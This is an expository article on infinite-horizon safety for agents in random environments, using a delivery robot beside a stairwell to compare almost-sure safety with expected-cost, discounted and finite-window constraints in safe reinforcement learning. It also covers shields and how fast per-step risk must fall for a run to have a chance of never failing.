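# Safety at Every Step of an Endless Run, and Its Weaker Substitutes: Safety in Expectation and over Finite Windows

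## What does it mean for an agent to be safe at every step of an endless run?

An agent that keeps acting with no planned end satisfies infinite-horizon safety if, with at least a stated probability, it never takes an unsafe step. The idea has roots in computer science, where researchers in the 1970s wanted to prove that programs meant to run forever could not reach a bad state. Researchers now also study it in control engineering and in reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which an agent learns by trial and error which actions bring reward. The same problem arises for robots and self-driving cars, but there what happens next depends partly on chance, and often nobody knows the odds. Much practical work requires less, limiting harm only on average or over a fixed number of steps.

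### A robot and a stairwell

A small example can define the terms. A delivery robot works on the upper floor of an office building and must never fall down the stairwell. At any moment it is in one of four *states*: at the depot, on the landing at the top of the stairs, in the back corridor, or at the bottom of the stairwell. At the depot it has three *actions*. It can wait there, take the short way to the landing, or take the long way to the back corridor. From the landing or the corridor it can only drive on, and it normally then delivers its parcel and returns to the depot.

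The robot's wheels sometimes slip. In the corridor they slip one time in ten, which only delays the robot a little, because it stays where it is and tries again. On the landing they slip once in a thousand crossings, and the robot falls down the stairs. No action can get it out of the stairwell, so the bottom is a *trap*, a state from which an agent can never return to safety.

These probabilities, which give the chance of each next state for each state and action, are called the *dynamics*. The states, actions and dynamics, together with a reward such as one point per delivery, form a *Markov decision process* (MDP), the standard model of an agent in a random environment. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. The *support* is the set of next states that can occur. For a robot driving on from the landing, the support consists of the depot and the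 bottom of the stairwell, even if the wheels were to slip only once in a million crossings.

A *policy* is the rule by which the agent picks its actions. It may depend only on the present state ("always take the long way") or on everything so far ("take the short way ten times, then the long way forever"). *The Value Problem for Multiple-Environment MDPs with Parity Objective* (Chatterjee, Doyen and colleagues, 2025) uses the broad definition, a function from the whole history to probabilities over actions. The probability of any finite stretch of behaviour is the product of the probabilities of its steps, which the policy and dynamics together determine. A *trajectory* or *run* is the full, endless sequence s₀, a₀, s₁, a₁, … of states and actions. Even a robot that lies at the bottom of the stairs forever has an endless run, in which the last state repeats.

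The *unsafe set* is the set of forbidden states. Here it contains only the bottom of the stairwell. All other states make up the safe set S.

### The requirement as a formula

Infinite-horizon safety is the condition

P( sₜ ∈ S for every t = 0, 1, 2, … ) ≥ 1 − δ

where δ is the tolerated chance of *ever* failing, over the whole run and not per step. Wu, Ong and Xue (2026), in *PAC Infinite-Time Safety Guarantees for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Probabilistic Distributions*, use the same condition with a different letter for δ. Laurenti and Lahijanian (2023), in *A Unifying Perspective for Safety of Stochastic Systems*, describe safety through the first exit time, the step at which the system first leaves the safe set. In those terms the first exit time must be infinite with probability at least 1 − δ.

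Suppose δ = 0.01. A robot that always goes the short way survives n crossings with probability 0.999ⁿ. That is about 37% after a thousand crossings and under 0.005% after ten thousand, and it shrinks towards zero, so the policy fails for any δ below 1. A robot that always goes the long way never falls. A robot that crosses the landing ten times and then takes the corridor forever has a 99.004% chance of never falling, so it just passes. An eleventh crossing would lower that to 98.9% and fail, because δ limits the total risk over the agent's entire existence and doesn't reset with time.

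Setting δ = 0 gives *almost-sure* safety, meaning that with probability one, no unsafe step ever occurs. The mixed policy no longer qualifies. Safety under every possible disturbance seems stricter, and is usually called *sure* satisfaction, as in *Sure-almost-sure and Sure-limit-sure Window Mean Payoff in Markov Decision Processes* (Gaba, 2026). To check it, one ignores the probabilities and treats the environment as an opponent who always picks the worst outcome.

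For many goals, almost-sure success differs from sure success. A robot in the back corridor will deliver its parcel with probability one, but its wheels could slip at every attempt forever. That run has probability zero, so delivery is almost sure but not sure. For safety in a finite MDP, the two are equivalent, as Chatterjee and colleagues point out. A run that fails does so at some particular step, after finitely many moves. Each of those moves has positive probability, so their product does too. If any possible run leads into the stairwell, the chance of a fall is therefore above zero. Almost-sure safety thus depends only on which transitions are possible (the support of the dynamics), not on their exact probabilities.

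The argument needs more care when the state is continuous, such as the robot's exact position. A single disturbance value may then have probability zero, so a run can fail under it without changing the overall probability of failure. Wu and colleagues make three assumptions that remove this difficulty: the next state varies continuously with the state and the disturbance, the safe region includes its boundary, and the values near any listed disturbance together have positive probability. If a disturbance throws the system out of the safe region, nearby disturbances then do too, and together they have a positive chance of occurring.

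Sure safety is often unattainable, because when the noise has no upper limit, some disturbance is always large enough to cause a failure. Liu, Ma and Chen (2025) give this reason in *Trajectory Optimization of Stochastic Systems under Chance Constraints via Set Erosion* for allowing a positive failure probability δ, such as one in ten thousand, though only over a limited period.

### Where the words "at all times" stand

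Two sentences sound nearly alike. One is "at each time, the robot is safe with probability 99%". The other is "with probability 99%, the robot is safe at all times". In symbols:

for every t: P( sₜ ∈ S ) ≥ 0.99

P( for every t: sₜ ∈ S ) ≥ 0.99

The lower line is infinite-horizon safety. It implies the upper one, but the upper one does not imply it. Suppose for now that a porter carries the robot back up after each fall, so that it can be safe again after an unsafe step. A robot that falls exactly once in every hundred steps, at an unpredictable moment, is safe at each step with probability 99%, but its chance of getting through a hundred steps without falling is zero. If the falls are independent of one another, the chance is 37% for a hundred steps and about 0.004% for a thousand. If one robot in a hundred leaves the factory with a fault that keeps it at the bottom of the stairs, and the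 rest never fall, the chance is 99% for the whole endless run. The probability of being safe at each step is 99% in all these cases, so knowing it only places the chance of a run with no unsafe steps somewhere between 0 and 99%.

Without the porter, a fall is permanent, so a robot that is safe at step 500 was safe at every earlier step. A 99% chance of being safe at each step, however late, is then the same as a 99% chance of being safe throughout the run. The difference matters for harms after which the run continues, such as a collision with a person. "99% safe at each step" can also mean that the *per-step risk*, the chance of an unsafe step given that none has occurred before, is 1%. If that risk stays at 1%, the robot is certain to fall eventually, with or without the porter.

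When δ = 0, requiring each step to be safe with probability one is the same as requiring all the steps together to be safe with probability one, because the steps are countable and a countable union of probability-zero events has probability zero. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, list one formulation in which a cost must stay under its limit with probability one at each step, which therefore covers all the steps jointly. They also include a version with a positive tolerance for the whole episode, which they call quite challenging to solve directly. Most earlier work replaces it with an approximation or adds assumptions.

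Statisticians know the same distinction from experiments that researchers monitor as the data arrive. An ordinary 95% confidence interval is valid at one sample size fixed in advance. A *confidence sequence* is a series of intervals, one for each sample size, that with 95% probability all contain the true value. *Confidence Horizons* (Mathis and Waudby-Smith, 2026) explains the difference by whether "for all t" stands inside or outside the probability. The paper also states that the inside version is equivalent to a guarantee at any single time, even one chosen by looking at the data so far.

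A short proof in *Confidence Sequences for Online Statistical Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes* (2026) carries over to the robot. If the robot is safe at all times with probability 99%, then an inspector who may decide at every step whether to look now will find it safe with probability at least 99%, whatever rule the inspector follows. For the converse, suppose this guarantee holds for every rule. The rule most likely to catch a failure by step n is to look at the first unsafe step, or at step n if there has been no failure by then. The guarantee under this rule limits the chance of any failure up to step n, and letting n grow extends that limit to the entire run.

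### What a finite stretch of a run can settle

In computer science, "safety" has a technical sense that closely fits this requirement. Lamport (1977), in *Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs*, divided claims about programs into safety properties, which state that something will not happen, and liveness properties, which state that something must happen. In his example, one process puts messages into a buffer of limited size while another takes them out. The program has a safety property if the first process never writes to a full buffer and the second never reads from an empty one. An example of a liveness property is that a program eventually finishes. Lamport (2024), in *A Retrospective of Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs*, explains that he needed the new notions because the older ones dealt with programs that stop, and few multiprocess algorithms were supposed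 to stop.

*Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) gave the exact definition some years later. It represents an execution as an infinite sequence of states and a property as a set of such sequences. A property is a safety property if every sequence that violates it has a finite beginning that no continuation can repair. *Safety and Liveness* (Tripakis, 2019) calls this beginning a bad prefix. If a robot falls at step 4,017, the run up to that step is a bad prefix for the property "never fell", because the property is false of the run whatever happens afterwards.

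A finite stretch of a run can reveal a violation, but it can't confirm that the whole run is safe. A robot that has taken 4,017 steps without a fall, or four million, may or may not fall later. The reverse is true of a liveness property such as "the robot delivers a parcel some day", which a single delivery confirms and no amount of waiting refutes.

Probability adds a complication that Lamport's programs did not have. The formula with δ describes all the runs a policy might produce, but an observer usually sees only one. A fall in that run refutes the claim that the robot is almost surely safe, but not the claim that it is safe with probability 99%, because the run may be among the unsafe 1%.

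Confirming that an agent is safe at every step requires reasoning about the system. Alpern and Schneider note that proofs of safety rest on an invariance argument. Lamport shows how to construct one: we find a condition that holds at the start, then check that any step from a state where it holds leads to another state where it holds. This finite check covers infinitely many steps. For the robot that always takes the long way, the condition is that it is at the depot or in the back corridor. The check is only as reliable as our knowledge of where each step can lead.

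### Three kinds of ignorance

With *known dynamics*, the designer knows every transition probability, so the problem is computational. Chatterjee and colleagues note that deciding which states of a finite MDP allow almost-sure safety takes a number of operations that grows at most with the square of the number of states times the number of actions. The problem is harder when the states are continuous or δ is positive.

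With *unknown probabilities*, the designer knows what can happen but not how often. Wu and colleagues study this setting, assuming that the law of motion and the set of possible disturbances are known and that the designer can draw a finite number of samples from the unknown distribution. The robot can still be almost surely safe by keeping off the landing, because almost-sure safety depends only on the support of the distribution. With a positive δ, the number of crossings the robot may make depends on how often its wheels slip. At δ = 0.01, it may cross the landing a hundred times if they slip once in ten thousand crossings, ten times if they slip once in a thousand, and once if they slip once in a hundred. A designer who knows nothing about the rate cannot permit even one crossing.

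Safety is harder to guarantee with *unknown outcomes*, where the designer does not know which next states are possible. Suppose the building plans are missing and a second stairwell may open off the back corridor. Chatterjee and colleagues study a simpler form of this problem, in which the agent knows only that its environment is one of a finite list. To be almost surely safe, it may take only actions that are safe in every environment still consistent with what it has seen. Their algorithm is fast for a short list, but its worst-case running time doubles with each environment added. For the robot with the missing plans, waiting is the only action at the depot that is safe whether or not the second stairwell exists.

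Two card games from the same paper show how differently experience reduces these last two kinds of ignorance. In one, somebody has removed a card from a pack, and the player may look at the top card and reshuffle as often as they like before naming the missing card. Seeing the queen of hearts proves that it is not missing, so a player who continues until only one card remains unseen wins with probability one. In the other game, somebody has added a duplicate card. Every card can turn up whichever one is doubled, and only the frequencies differ, so the player can make the chance of a wrong guess as small as they like but never zero. A single observation can therefore reveal a difference in what is possible, but the robot with the missing plans makes that observation only by falling.

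### Safe while learning, or safe afterwards

A claim of safety may or may not cover the time an agent spends learning. The formula above includes that time because it starts at t = 0, while a claim about the finished policy applies only after training ends. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that a violation may be rare but catastrophic, and unacceptable during training as well.

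Ordinary learning methods do badly by that standard. In a common exercise, an agent crosses a grid beside a cliff, taking a random action one time in ten in order to explore. One widely used algorithm correctly learns that the best route runs along the edge, but its random moves keep taking it over. In *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models* (2026), an agent that learned by acting in the real environment spent roughly 50,000 steps in forbidden areas before it performed well. Even then it did not avoid them entirely, because its training rewarded only performance. Four other methods had no unsafe steps during training because they trained inside a learned simulator. The cliff exercise also returns the agent to the start after each fall, and conventional algorithms generally rely on being able to recover in this way. Wachi and colleagues observe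 that these algorithms assume every state remains reachable from every other, which is false for an agent that cannot recover from a catastrophic action.

An agent can do much better if it is given the right knowledge beforehand. In *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025), a filter monitored the learner's actions in two simulated navigation tasks. With a valid filter, the learner committed no violations during training and ended with rewards at least as high as those of unfiltered methods. With an approximate filter that sometimes erred, violations fell considerably but did not disappear. An agent that never stops learning has no later phase in which to be safe, so for an endless run in an unfamiliar environment, violations have to be counted from the first step.

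## What do limits on expected harm and guarantees over finite windows allow?

Limits on average harm, or on the chance of an unsafe step within a fixed number of steps, are easier to estimate and optimise than infinite-horizon safety. Some come close to infinite-horizon safety, but others allow a policy that is certain to fail eventually.

### Seven ways to write the constraint

Wachi and colleagues sort the common constraints into seven formulations. In each, the agent maximizes expected reward over an episode of H steps, where H is fixed and finite, while meeting the constraint. Every state and action has a *cost* c between 0 and 1. A *discount factor* γ, also between 0 and 1, gives later costs less weight by multiplying the cost at step t by γᵗ. The limit is ξ, or ξₜ if it can change from step to step.

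| Constraint | Condition |
|---|---|
| Expected cumulative cost | E[ Σ γᵗcₜ ] ≤ ξ |
| State constraint | E[ Σ γᵗ·1(sₜ is unsafe) ] ≤ ξ |
| Joint chance constraint | P( some sₜ is unsafe ) ≤ ξ |
| Expected instantaneous cost | E[ cₜ ] ≤ ξₜ for every t |
| Almost-sure cumulative cost | P( Σ γᵗcₜ ≤ ξ ) = 1 |
| Almost-sure instantaneous cost, fixed limit | P( cₜ ≤ ξ ) = 1 for every t |
| Almost-sure instantaneous cost, varying limit | P( cₜ ≤ ξₜ ) = 1 for every t |

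E is the average over the runs a policy might produce, and 1(…) equals 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. The joint chance constraint is infinite-horizon safety applied only up to step H, with ξ in place of δ. The state constraint is an expected cumulative cost constraint in which an unsafe step has cost 1 and any other step has cost 0.

A limit on a total can be turned into a limit on each step. If a robot may scrape the wall at most three times per episode, then the number of scrapes at each step must not exceed the number it has left. Wachi and colleagues use this conversion to show that the almost-sure instantaneous form with a varying limit covers the other two almost-sure forms. Likewise, the expected instantaneous form covers the expected cumulative cost and the state constraint. After the conversion, a designer can't set the limits ξₜ in advance, because they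 depend on the cost the policy has already incurred. In the almost-sure case the agent can keep count during the run, but in the expected case the remaining allowance is an average over possible runs, so the agent cannot work it out from its current run alone.

A total that never exceeds 5 cannot average more than 5, so an almost-sure limit on a total implies the same limit on its expectation, but the converse is false.

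### From the average number of falls to the chance of any fall

One of the theorems in the survey connects averages with the chance of a clean run. Let N be the number of unsafe steps in a run. If there are none, N is 0, and otherwise N is at least 1. The quantity 1(N ≥ 1) is therefore never larger than N, and averaging both over all runs gives

P( at least one unsafe step ) ≤ E[N] = Σ P( sₜ is unsafe )

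By *Boole's inequality*, the chance that at least one of several events happens is no greater than the sum of their separate chances. If a policy averages at most 0.01 unsafe steps per episode, at least 99% of its episodes have none. Wachi and colleagues call the undiscounted limit on unsafe steps a conservative approximation of the joint chance constraint, because every policy that meets the limit also meets the joint constraint, but some policies that meet the joint constraint exceed the limit. In the earlier example of a factory fault, one robot in a hundred spends every step at the bottom of the stairs. Over 1,000 steps, the average across all the robots is ten unsafe steps, although 99% of them never fall.

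The survey works with finite episodes and mentions in a footnote that its key ideas extend to infinite ones. Boole's inequality does extend, since it holds for any countable collection of events. A limit on the expected number of unsafe steps can therefore give infinite-horizon safety. If that number, summed over the whole run without discounting, is at most δ, the run has no unsafe steps with probability at least 1 − δ. If the harm is permanent, the designer can count it once, when it happens, and the expected count then equals the probability that it ever happens.

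The implication fails if the designer sets the limit at 1 or more, discounts later costs, or stops counting at step H.

### An average of five units of damage

*Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints* (Castellano, Min and colleagues, 2021) gives an example with a high limit. An agent repeatedly chooses between left and right. Going left earns one unit of reward, causes one unit of damage and lets the agent choose again. Going right ends the episode.

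If the damage must never exceed 5, the best policy goes left five times and then right, causing exactly 5 units of damage in every run. If only the average damage must be at most 5, the policy in the paper goes left with probability 5/6 at every turn. The chance of at least k units of damage is then (5/6)ᵏ, which gives an average of exactly 5. One run in six ends with no damage, but a third of the runs have more than five units, about 16% have ten or more, and 2.6% have twenty or more. If a sixth unit destroys the machine, this policy destroys it in one run out of three, even though the average damage is within the limit.

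Both policies also earn a reward of 5 on average, so the limit on expected damage does not favor the predictable one. The erratic policy appears because researchers usually search among policies that depend only on the present state, which are sufficient when the goal and the constraint are both averages. Here the state is the same at every turn, so such a policy must go left with the same probability each time. The only such policy that never exceeds 5 units of damage always goes right and earns nothing. Castellano and colleagues solve this by adding the remaining damage budget to the state, which lets the agent go left until the budget runs out.

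A low limit removes most of the difference. If the damage may average only 0.01, the agent goes left with probability 0.01/1.01, and just under 1% of runs have any damage. Whether that is good enough depends on the harm. *Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of Mars rovers, where one violation could end the mission. Engineers want such a rover to be safe with high probability, and a constraint that holds "on average" does not serve that purpose.

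### What discounting hides

Suppose that the per-step risk is 0.001, that a failure costs 1 at the moment it happens, and that γ = 0.99. The robot has survived the first t steps with probability 0.999ᵗ, so the expected discounted cost is

Σ 0.99ᵗ × 0.999ᵗ × 0.001 = 0.001 / (1 − 0.99 × 0.999) ≈ 0.091

This policy meets a limit of 0.1, but the robot is certain to fail eventually and is more likely than not to have failed by step 693. Another policy that meets the limit keeps the robot safe for 230 steps and then drives it down the stairs, at a discounted cost of 0.99²³⁰, or about 0.099.

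*Safe Policies for Reinforcement Learning via Primal-Dual Methods* (Paternain, Calvo-Fullana and colleagues, 2019) describes an equivalence that explains these results. A discounted sum has the same expected value as an ordinary sum over a run that stops at random, continuing after each step with probability γ. At γ = 0.99 such a run lasts 100 steps on average. The figure of 0.091 is therefore the chance that the robot fails before the random stop. Limiting this chance is reasonable if somebody will retire the robot after roughly a hundred steps, but an agent that acts without end has no such stop.

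A stricter limit can protect a longer stretch. For any chosen step T,

P( unsafe at some t ≤ T ) ≤ Σ P( unsafe at t ), over t ≤ T
≤ γ⁻ᵀ × Σ γᵗ P( unsafe at t ), over all t

The first line is Boole's inequality, and the second holds because γᵗ is at least γᵀ for every step up to T. A policy whose expected discounted number of unsafe steps is at most γᵀδ is therefore safe up to step T with probability at least 1 − δ. Paternain and colleagues prove a theorem of this form. With γ = 0.99, keeping the first 1,000 steps safe with probability at least 0.9 means lowering the limit from 0.1 to about 0.000004. T can be as large as the designer likes, but any positive limit still allows a policy that is certain to fail at some later step. A limit of zero would cover every step, and only almost-surely safe policies meet it.

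To ensure that some policy can meet such a strict limit, the theorem also assumes that there is a policy whose chance of *ever* failing is at most γᵀ(1 − γ)δ, about four in a hundred million in this example. A designer who wants a guarantee for 1,000 steps is thus assuming that a far safer policy exists for the endless run. Tasks that end after a known number of steps need no discount, and the corresponding theorem covers the whole task. It assumes that there is a policy whose chance of failure is at most δ divided by the number of steps.

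### Repeated windows

A finite-window guarantee limits the chance of an unsafe step within H steps, without discounting later steps. Suppose each window is safe with probability 0.999, independently of the others. The chance that all n windows are safe is 0.999ⁿ, which falls to one half after about 693 windows. If a window lasts ten seconds, the chance falls to one half in just under two hours and to about 0.02% after a full day.

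This calculation doesn't require the windows to be independent. If the guarantee holds for each window whatever state it starts in and whatever happened before, the chance of staying safe through all n windows is *at least* 0.999ⁿ. *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2025) derives a bound of this form for repeated use of a controller with a safety filter. It also constructs a system with one safe and one unsafe state in which the chance of staying safe exactly equals the bound, so no better bound can hold in general.

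Boole's inequality allows the risks of the windows to be added even if nobody knows how the windows depend on one another. The chance of a failure within n windows is at most 0.001n, a bound that is uninformative once n reaches 1,000. *AI Harness* (2026) adds risks in this way for agents built on foundation models, which are large models trained for general use. The agent starts in a set of states that its safeguards can keep it in, and it stays there for H steps unless an assumption behind the safeguards fails. The chance of such a failure during those steps is at most the sum of the failure chances at each step. The paper warns that a failure mode the designers left out is an error in the specification until somebody supplies a model of it, and that it does not automatically have a known probability to add to the sum.

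The actual record may be better than these bounds if failures are concentrated in a few faulty robots. Otherwise, the chance of a clean record can stay above zero forever only if the risk per window shrinks fast enough.

A guarantee that holds only from the robot's usual starting position is weaker still. The robot may finish the first window safely but in a position from which it cannot stay safe through the second.

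### When H steps of foresight are too few

Many systems start a new window at every step. Before the agent acts, a filter called a *shield* simulates the next H steps and replaces the action if it leads to an unsafe state. The agent can still enter a safe state from which it can no longer avoid reaching an unsafe one.

*Searching for Optimal Runtime Assurance via Reachability and Reinforcement Learning* (2023) shows this in a system with a start state, a middle state and an unsafe state. At the start, a cautious action keeps the system where it is and earns no reward, while a bold action earns a reward and leads to the middle state. From there, both actions lead to the unsafe state. A filter that checks only whether the next state is unsafe allows the bold action, after which no action can keep the system safe.

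The paper's remedy is a filter that allows only actions leading to states from which a trusted backup controller can keep the system safe. This works but can be too strict. In a variation of the example, the bold action leads from the middle state back to the start, so an agent could safely take it forever. The backup controller always takes the cautious action, which is fatal in the middle state. The filter therefore never allows the bold action, and the agent earns nothing.

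A shield that looks further ahead can still miss dangers beyond its horizon. In an example from *Approximate Model-Based Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2023), a robot that looks two squares ahead can avoid a nearby vat of acid. But it cannot tell that a conveyor belt leads to another vat, and once it is on the belt it can't get off. *Do Androids Dream of Electric Fences?* (2021) states more generally that a shield that looks H steps ahead can fail when more than H steps separate the fatal action from the violation.

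*Shielding Atari Games with Bounded Prescience* (2021) therefore guarantees only "bounded safety". Its shield runs the game's own program H steps forward and blocks any action that does not begin a safe path of that length. If no action does, the original policy chooses. This still counts as bounded safety, because no safe path was available. The number of possible paths grows exponentially with H, up to nᴴ for n actions per step. With three actions, there are up to 59,049 paths over ten steps and about 3.5 billion over twenty. Later methods simulate a compressed, learned version of the environment, and one of them looks 15 steps ahead. *Approximate Model-Based Shielding* adds a learned estimate of the danger beyond the last simulated step. This lets the agent take later dangers into account, but its safety then also depends on the estimate.

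Looking a fixed number of steps ahead is enough if disasters always happen soon after they become unavoidable. Thomas, Luo and Ma (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future*, consider a car that approaches a pedestrian. They call a state *irrecoverable* if the car has not yet hit the pedestrian but is too close and too fast to stop in time. To avoid such states, the car only has to look ahead as far as the time it needs to stop. At 20 metres per second, with a braking deceleration of 8 metres per second squared, that is 2.5 seconds, or 25 steps at ten decisions per second.

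The general assumption, *rapid failure*, is that, for some number L, every sequence of actions from an irrecoverable state leads to a violation within L steps. If a planner with a perfect model finds an L-step path without violations from the next state, that state cannot be irrecoverable, so there is a safe way to continue from it forever. The planner can repeat the check at every later step with the same result. A finite check therefore gives infinite-horizon safety, because the assumption excludes slow disasters, such as a long conveyor belt that carries the agent to a violation.

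Thomas and colleagues turn this into a rule for setting penalties. An agent that enters an unsafe state remains there and loses C at every step from then on. If the ordinary rewards lie between r_min and r_max, the best policy never takes an unsafe action as long as

C > (r_max − r_min) / γᴸ − r_max

With rewards between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.99, a penalty of 0.11 is enough if disasters take at most ten steps to unfold. If they can take a thousand, the penalty must be about 23,000, and if they can take any length of time, no finite penalty is enough. In tests on four simulated robots with a learned model and a ten-step look-ahead, the method had a fraction of the violations of competing methods and performed similarly or better.

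The proof applies to deterministic systems. An appendix sketches an extension to random ones, in which an action counts as irrecoverable if even the best later behaviour leaves a chance of at least p of ever reaching an unsafe state. Rapid failure means that any such action leads to a violation within L steps with probability at least q. The formula for the penalty has qγᴸ − p in its denominator, which must be positive for the derivation to be valid. But the appendix also notes that q cannot exceed p, which makes the denominator negative. The argument could still work in an environment with a clear gap, where every action leaves a risk either below 1% or above 50%. It fails if every state has a small constant risk, such as 0.001 per step, because failure is certain in the long run but a ten-step look-ahead shows a risk of only about 1%.

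Another approach is to assume that the agent always has a way out. In the formulation that Wachi and colleagues propose for cases like the Mars rover, the cost of every step must stay under a limit. If the limit is 0.1, an agent may reach a state where every available action has a cost of 0.5, so none is acceptable. They therefore assume an emergency stop that can always return the agent to its starting state from anywhere. In an office building, a porter may be able to do this for a robot. Such a stop is hard to arrange on Mars, and they leave to future work the case where the agent must learn to return by itself.

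### Why expected cost remains the usual choice

Expected cumulative cost is popular mainly because it fits the existing mathematics of reinforcement learning. Costs add up over a run just as rewards do. If both have the same discount factor, the expected total of "reward minus λ times cost" equals the expected total reward minus λ times the expected total cost. *Lagrangian methods* can therefore train the agent with an ordinary algorithm on this combined reward. They raise λ if the resulting policy exceeds the cost limit and lower it if the policy stays well below the limit. *Primal-dual* algorithms alternate between updating the policy and updating λ.

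Paternain and colleagues show that if some policy meets the constraint with a margin, then with the right weight on the constraint, the combined problem has the same optimal value as the constrained one. When a neural network represents the policy, the two values differ slightly, and the difference shrinks as the network becomes able to represent more policies.

A designer could also choose a fixed penalty by hand, but the right size is hard to guess. A large penalty can produce an agent that is safe only because it never attempts its task. In *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated humanoid robot to squat without dropping too low. A standard algorithm with a well-chosen penalty did about as well as their method, but the right penalty varied greatly from task to task.

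The joint chance constraint is harder to train on, because an episode counts as safe only if every step is safe. The method in the same paper can handle this constraint in theory, but in practice learning tended to stall when the only constraint signal was whether the whole episode had been safe, possibly because that signal is sparse. For their experiments, Mestres and colleagues went back to a cost at every step, chosen so that Boole's inequality limits the chance of a violation.

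The widely used software libraries also mostly implement the expected and almost-sure cumulative forms, according to Wachi and colleagues. Much of this work guarantees safety only after learning has converged, if at all. Among the methods in the survey that learn by acting under an expected cumulative limit, only DOPE has a safety guarantee during training. All but one of the methods listed for the almost-sure instantaneous form with a fixed limit have such a guarantee. The stricter forms usually give greater safety but lower reward.

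### What the methods of 2026 guarantee

Recent methods extend expected-cost guarantees to the learning period. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Vignola, Lee and colleagues, 2026) studies an agent that does not know its environment's law of motion but has a rough model and a bound on its error. The agent draws many candidate laws of motion from a probability distribution around the rough model. It considers only policies whose expected cost stays below a slightly tightened limit under *every* candidate. With enough candidates, at least one is very probably close to the truth, in which case the policy also meets the original limit in the real environment. After each episode, the agent uses the new data to narrow the set of candidates.

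The main safety theorem says that, with probability at least 1 − 2δ, the expected cost is within the limit in every episode, including those in which the agent is still learning. This probability applies to all the episodes jointly, but the limit applies only to the average cost. If the limit is 0.1 collisions per episode, an agent can stay within it throughout 1,000 episodes and still collide about 100 times.

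The theorem assumes that the model's error is bounded and that at least one policy is safe under every law of motion the bound allows. Vignola and colleagues remark that without any such prior knowledge the problem is generally ill-posed, because no policy can be certified as safe. The proof also relies on finite episodes. For a given distance between the truth and the nearest candidate, the safety margin grows with the square of the episode's length. To keep the margin small, the agent needs a candidate closer to the truth and therefore more candidates. The theorem can require a very large number of them, but the researchers found that far fewer were sufficient in practice.

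They also tested a version with neural networks on a remote-controlled race car that had to drive around a stack of tyres. The car started with a policy learned from recorded drives, then improved on it while staying within a limit on the kinetic energy lost in collisions throughout. A comparison version that relied on the average prediction of its networks, instead of requiring all of them to agree, lost more energy in collisions during training. The theorem covers a different type of model, Gaussian processes. Vignola and colleagues leave two extensions to future work: learning without resets between episodes, and limits that apply to every state instead of to a total.

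Mestres and colleagues limit how much each update can change the policy, so that a policy that meets the constraint still meets it after the update, up to a small error. The constraint can limit an expected cost or the chance of an unsafe step within an episode, so the method can guarantee, for example, that with high confidence the chance of a collision in an episode is below a given level. They trained policies in ten-second simulated episodes and then ran them on real robots without further training. A humanoid learned to walk, squat and crawl with far fewer violations than under a standard algorithm, and a small drone avoided moving obstacles. Violation rates during training were low but not zero.

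The experiments used a discounted cost, which weakens the limit on the chance of a violation, and the paper calculates by how much. A humanoid episode has about 500 steps. If the aim is a 99% chance of an episode without a violation, a discount factor of 0.999 reduces the guaranteed chance to 98.7%, and a factor of 0.99 would reduce it to about 70%. The loss grows with the length of the episode, so a designer who compensates with a stricter cost limit has to make it stricter still for longer episodes.

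The guarantee for the training period needs a great deal of data. Estimating the chance of a violation to within 0.01 at every one of 1,000 updates, with 95% confidence overall, requires about 226,000 trial runs per update under the paper's formula. Estimating the direction in which to change the policy requires still more. Mestres and colleagues state that their experiments did not meet this requirement and that the robots were much safer in practice than the theory could guarantee. Confidence also declines as training continues. If each update has a chance ε of going wrong, the guarantee for K updates holds with probability at least 1 − Kε. With a fixed number of trial runs per update, this lower bound eventually falls to zero for an agent that never stops learning.

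## When is the chance of never failing above zero?

An agent can have a chance of never failing only if its risk shrinks over time, and there is an exact condition on how fast it must shrink. If the region is bounded and its rules stay fixed, the risk can shrink fast enough only if some part of the region carries no risk.

### How fast the risk must fall

Let rₜ be the per-step risk at step t. To get through n steps, the agent must survive step 1, then step 2 given that it survived step 1, and so on. Multiplying these chances gives

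P( no unsafe step up to n ) = (1 − r₁)(1 − r₂) ⋯ (1 − rₙ)

The chance of never failing is the limit of this product as n grows. If every rₜ is below 1, the limit is above zero exactly when the sum r₁ + r₂ + r₃ + … is finite.

If the risks sum to infinity, the chance of never failing is zero. Each factor 1 − r is at most e⁻ʳ, so the product is at most e raised to minus the sum of the risks, which shrinks to zero as the sum grows without limit. If the sum is finite, the risks after some step T add up to less than one half. By Boole's inequality, an agent that is safe up to T then has a better than even chance of never failing afterwards. Its chance of reaching T safely is also positive, because it is a product of finitely many positive numbers.

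Suppose the risk at step t is 0.01/t². The risks add up to 0.01 × π²/6, or about 0.0164, so the chance of never failing is at least 98.35%. Euler's product formula for the sine gives the exact value, sin(0.1π)/(0.1π), which is about 98.36%.

A risk of 0.01/t at step t also starts at 1% and shrinks towards zero, but the sum of the risks grows without limit, like a logarithm. The chance of surviving n steps is about 0.994 × n^(−0.01), which falls towards zero very slowly.

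| Length of run | Risk 0.01 at every step | Risk 0.01/t | Risk 0.01/t² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 steps | 36.6% | 94.9% | 98.4% |
| 1 million steps | practically 0 | 86.6% | 98.4% |
| 1 trillion steps | practically 0 | 75.4% | 98.4% |
| endless | 0 | 0 | 98.4% |

If a robot's risk of failure at step t is 0.01/t, its chance of never failing is zero, but its chance of survival falls very slowly. After making ten decisions a second since the Big Bang, it would still have had about a 65% chance of surviving until today. If the risk declines slightly faster, as 0.01/t^1.1, the chance of survival is 92% after a million steps and 90% for the endless run.

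The delivery robot's wheels slip on average once in a thousand crossings of the landing. Spacing the crossings further apart doesn't prevent a fall if the robot still crosses infinitely often. For example, it is certain to fall eventually if it takes the short way across the landing on deliveries 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. It is also certain to fall if it takes the short way at random with probability 1/t on delivery t, because the risks, 0.001/t, add up to infinity. If the probability is 1/t² instead, the robot makes fewer than two crossings on average over the whole run, and its chance of never falling is about 99.8%.

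### Where independence matters

The product formula holds even if failures at different steps depend on one another, because each rₜ is conditional on the agent having survived so far. Independence matters if the calculation starts instead from pₜ, the unconditional chance that the state at step t is unsafe.

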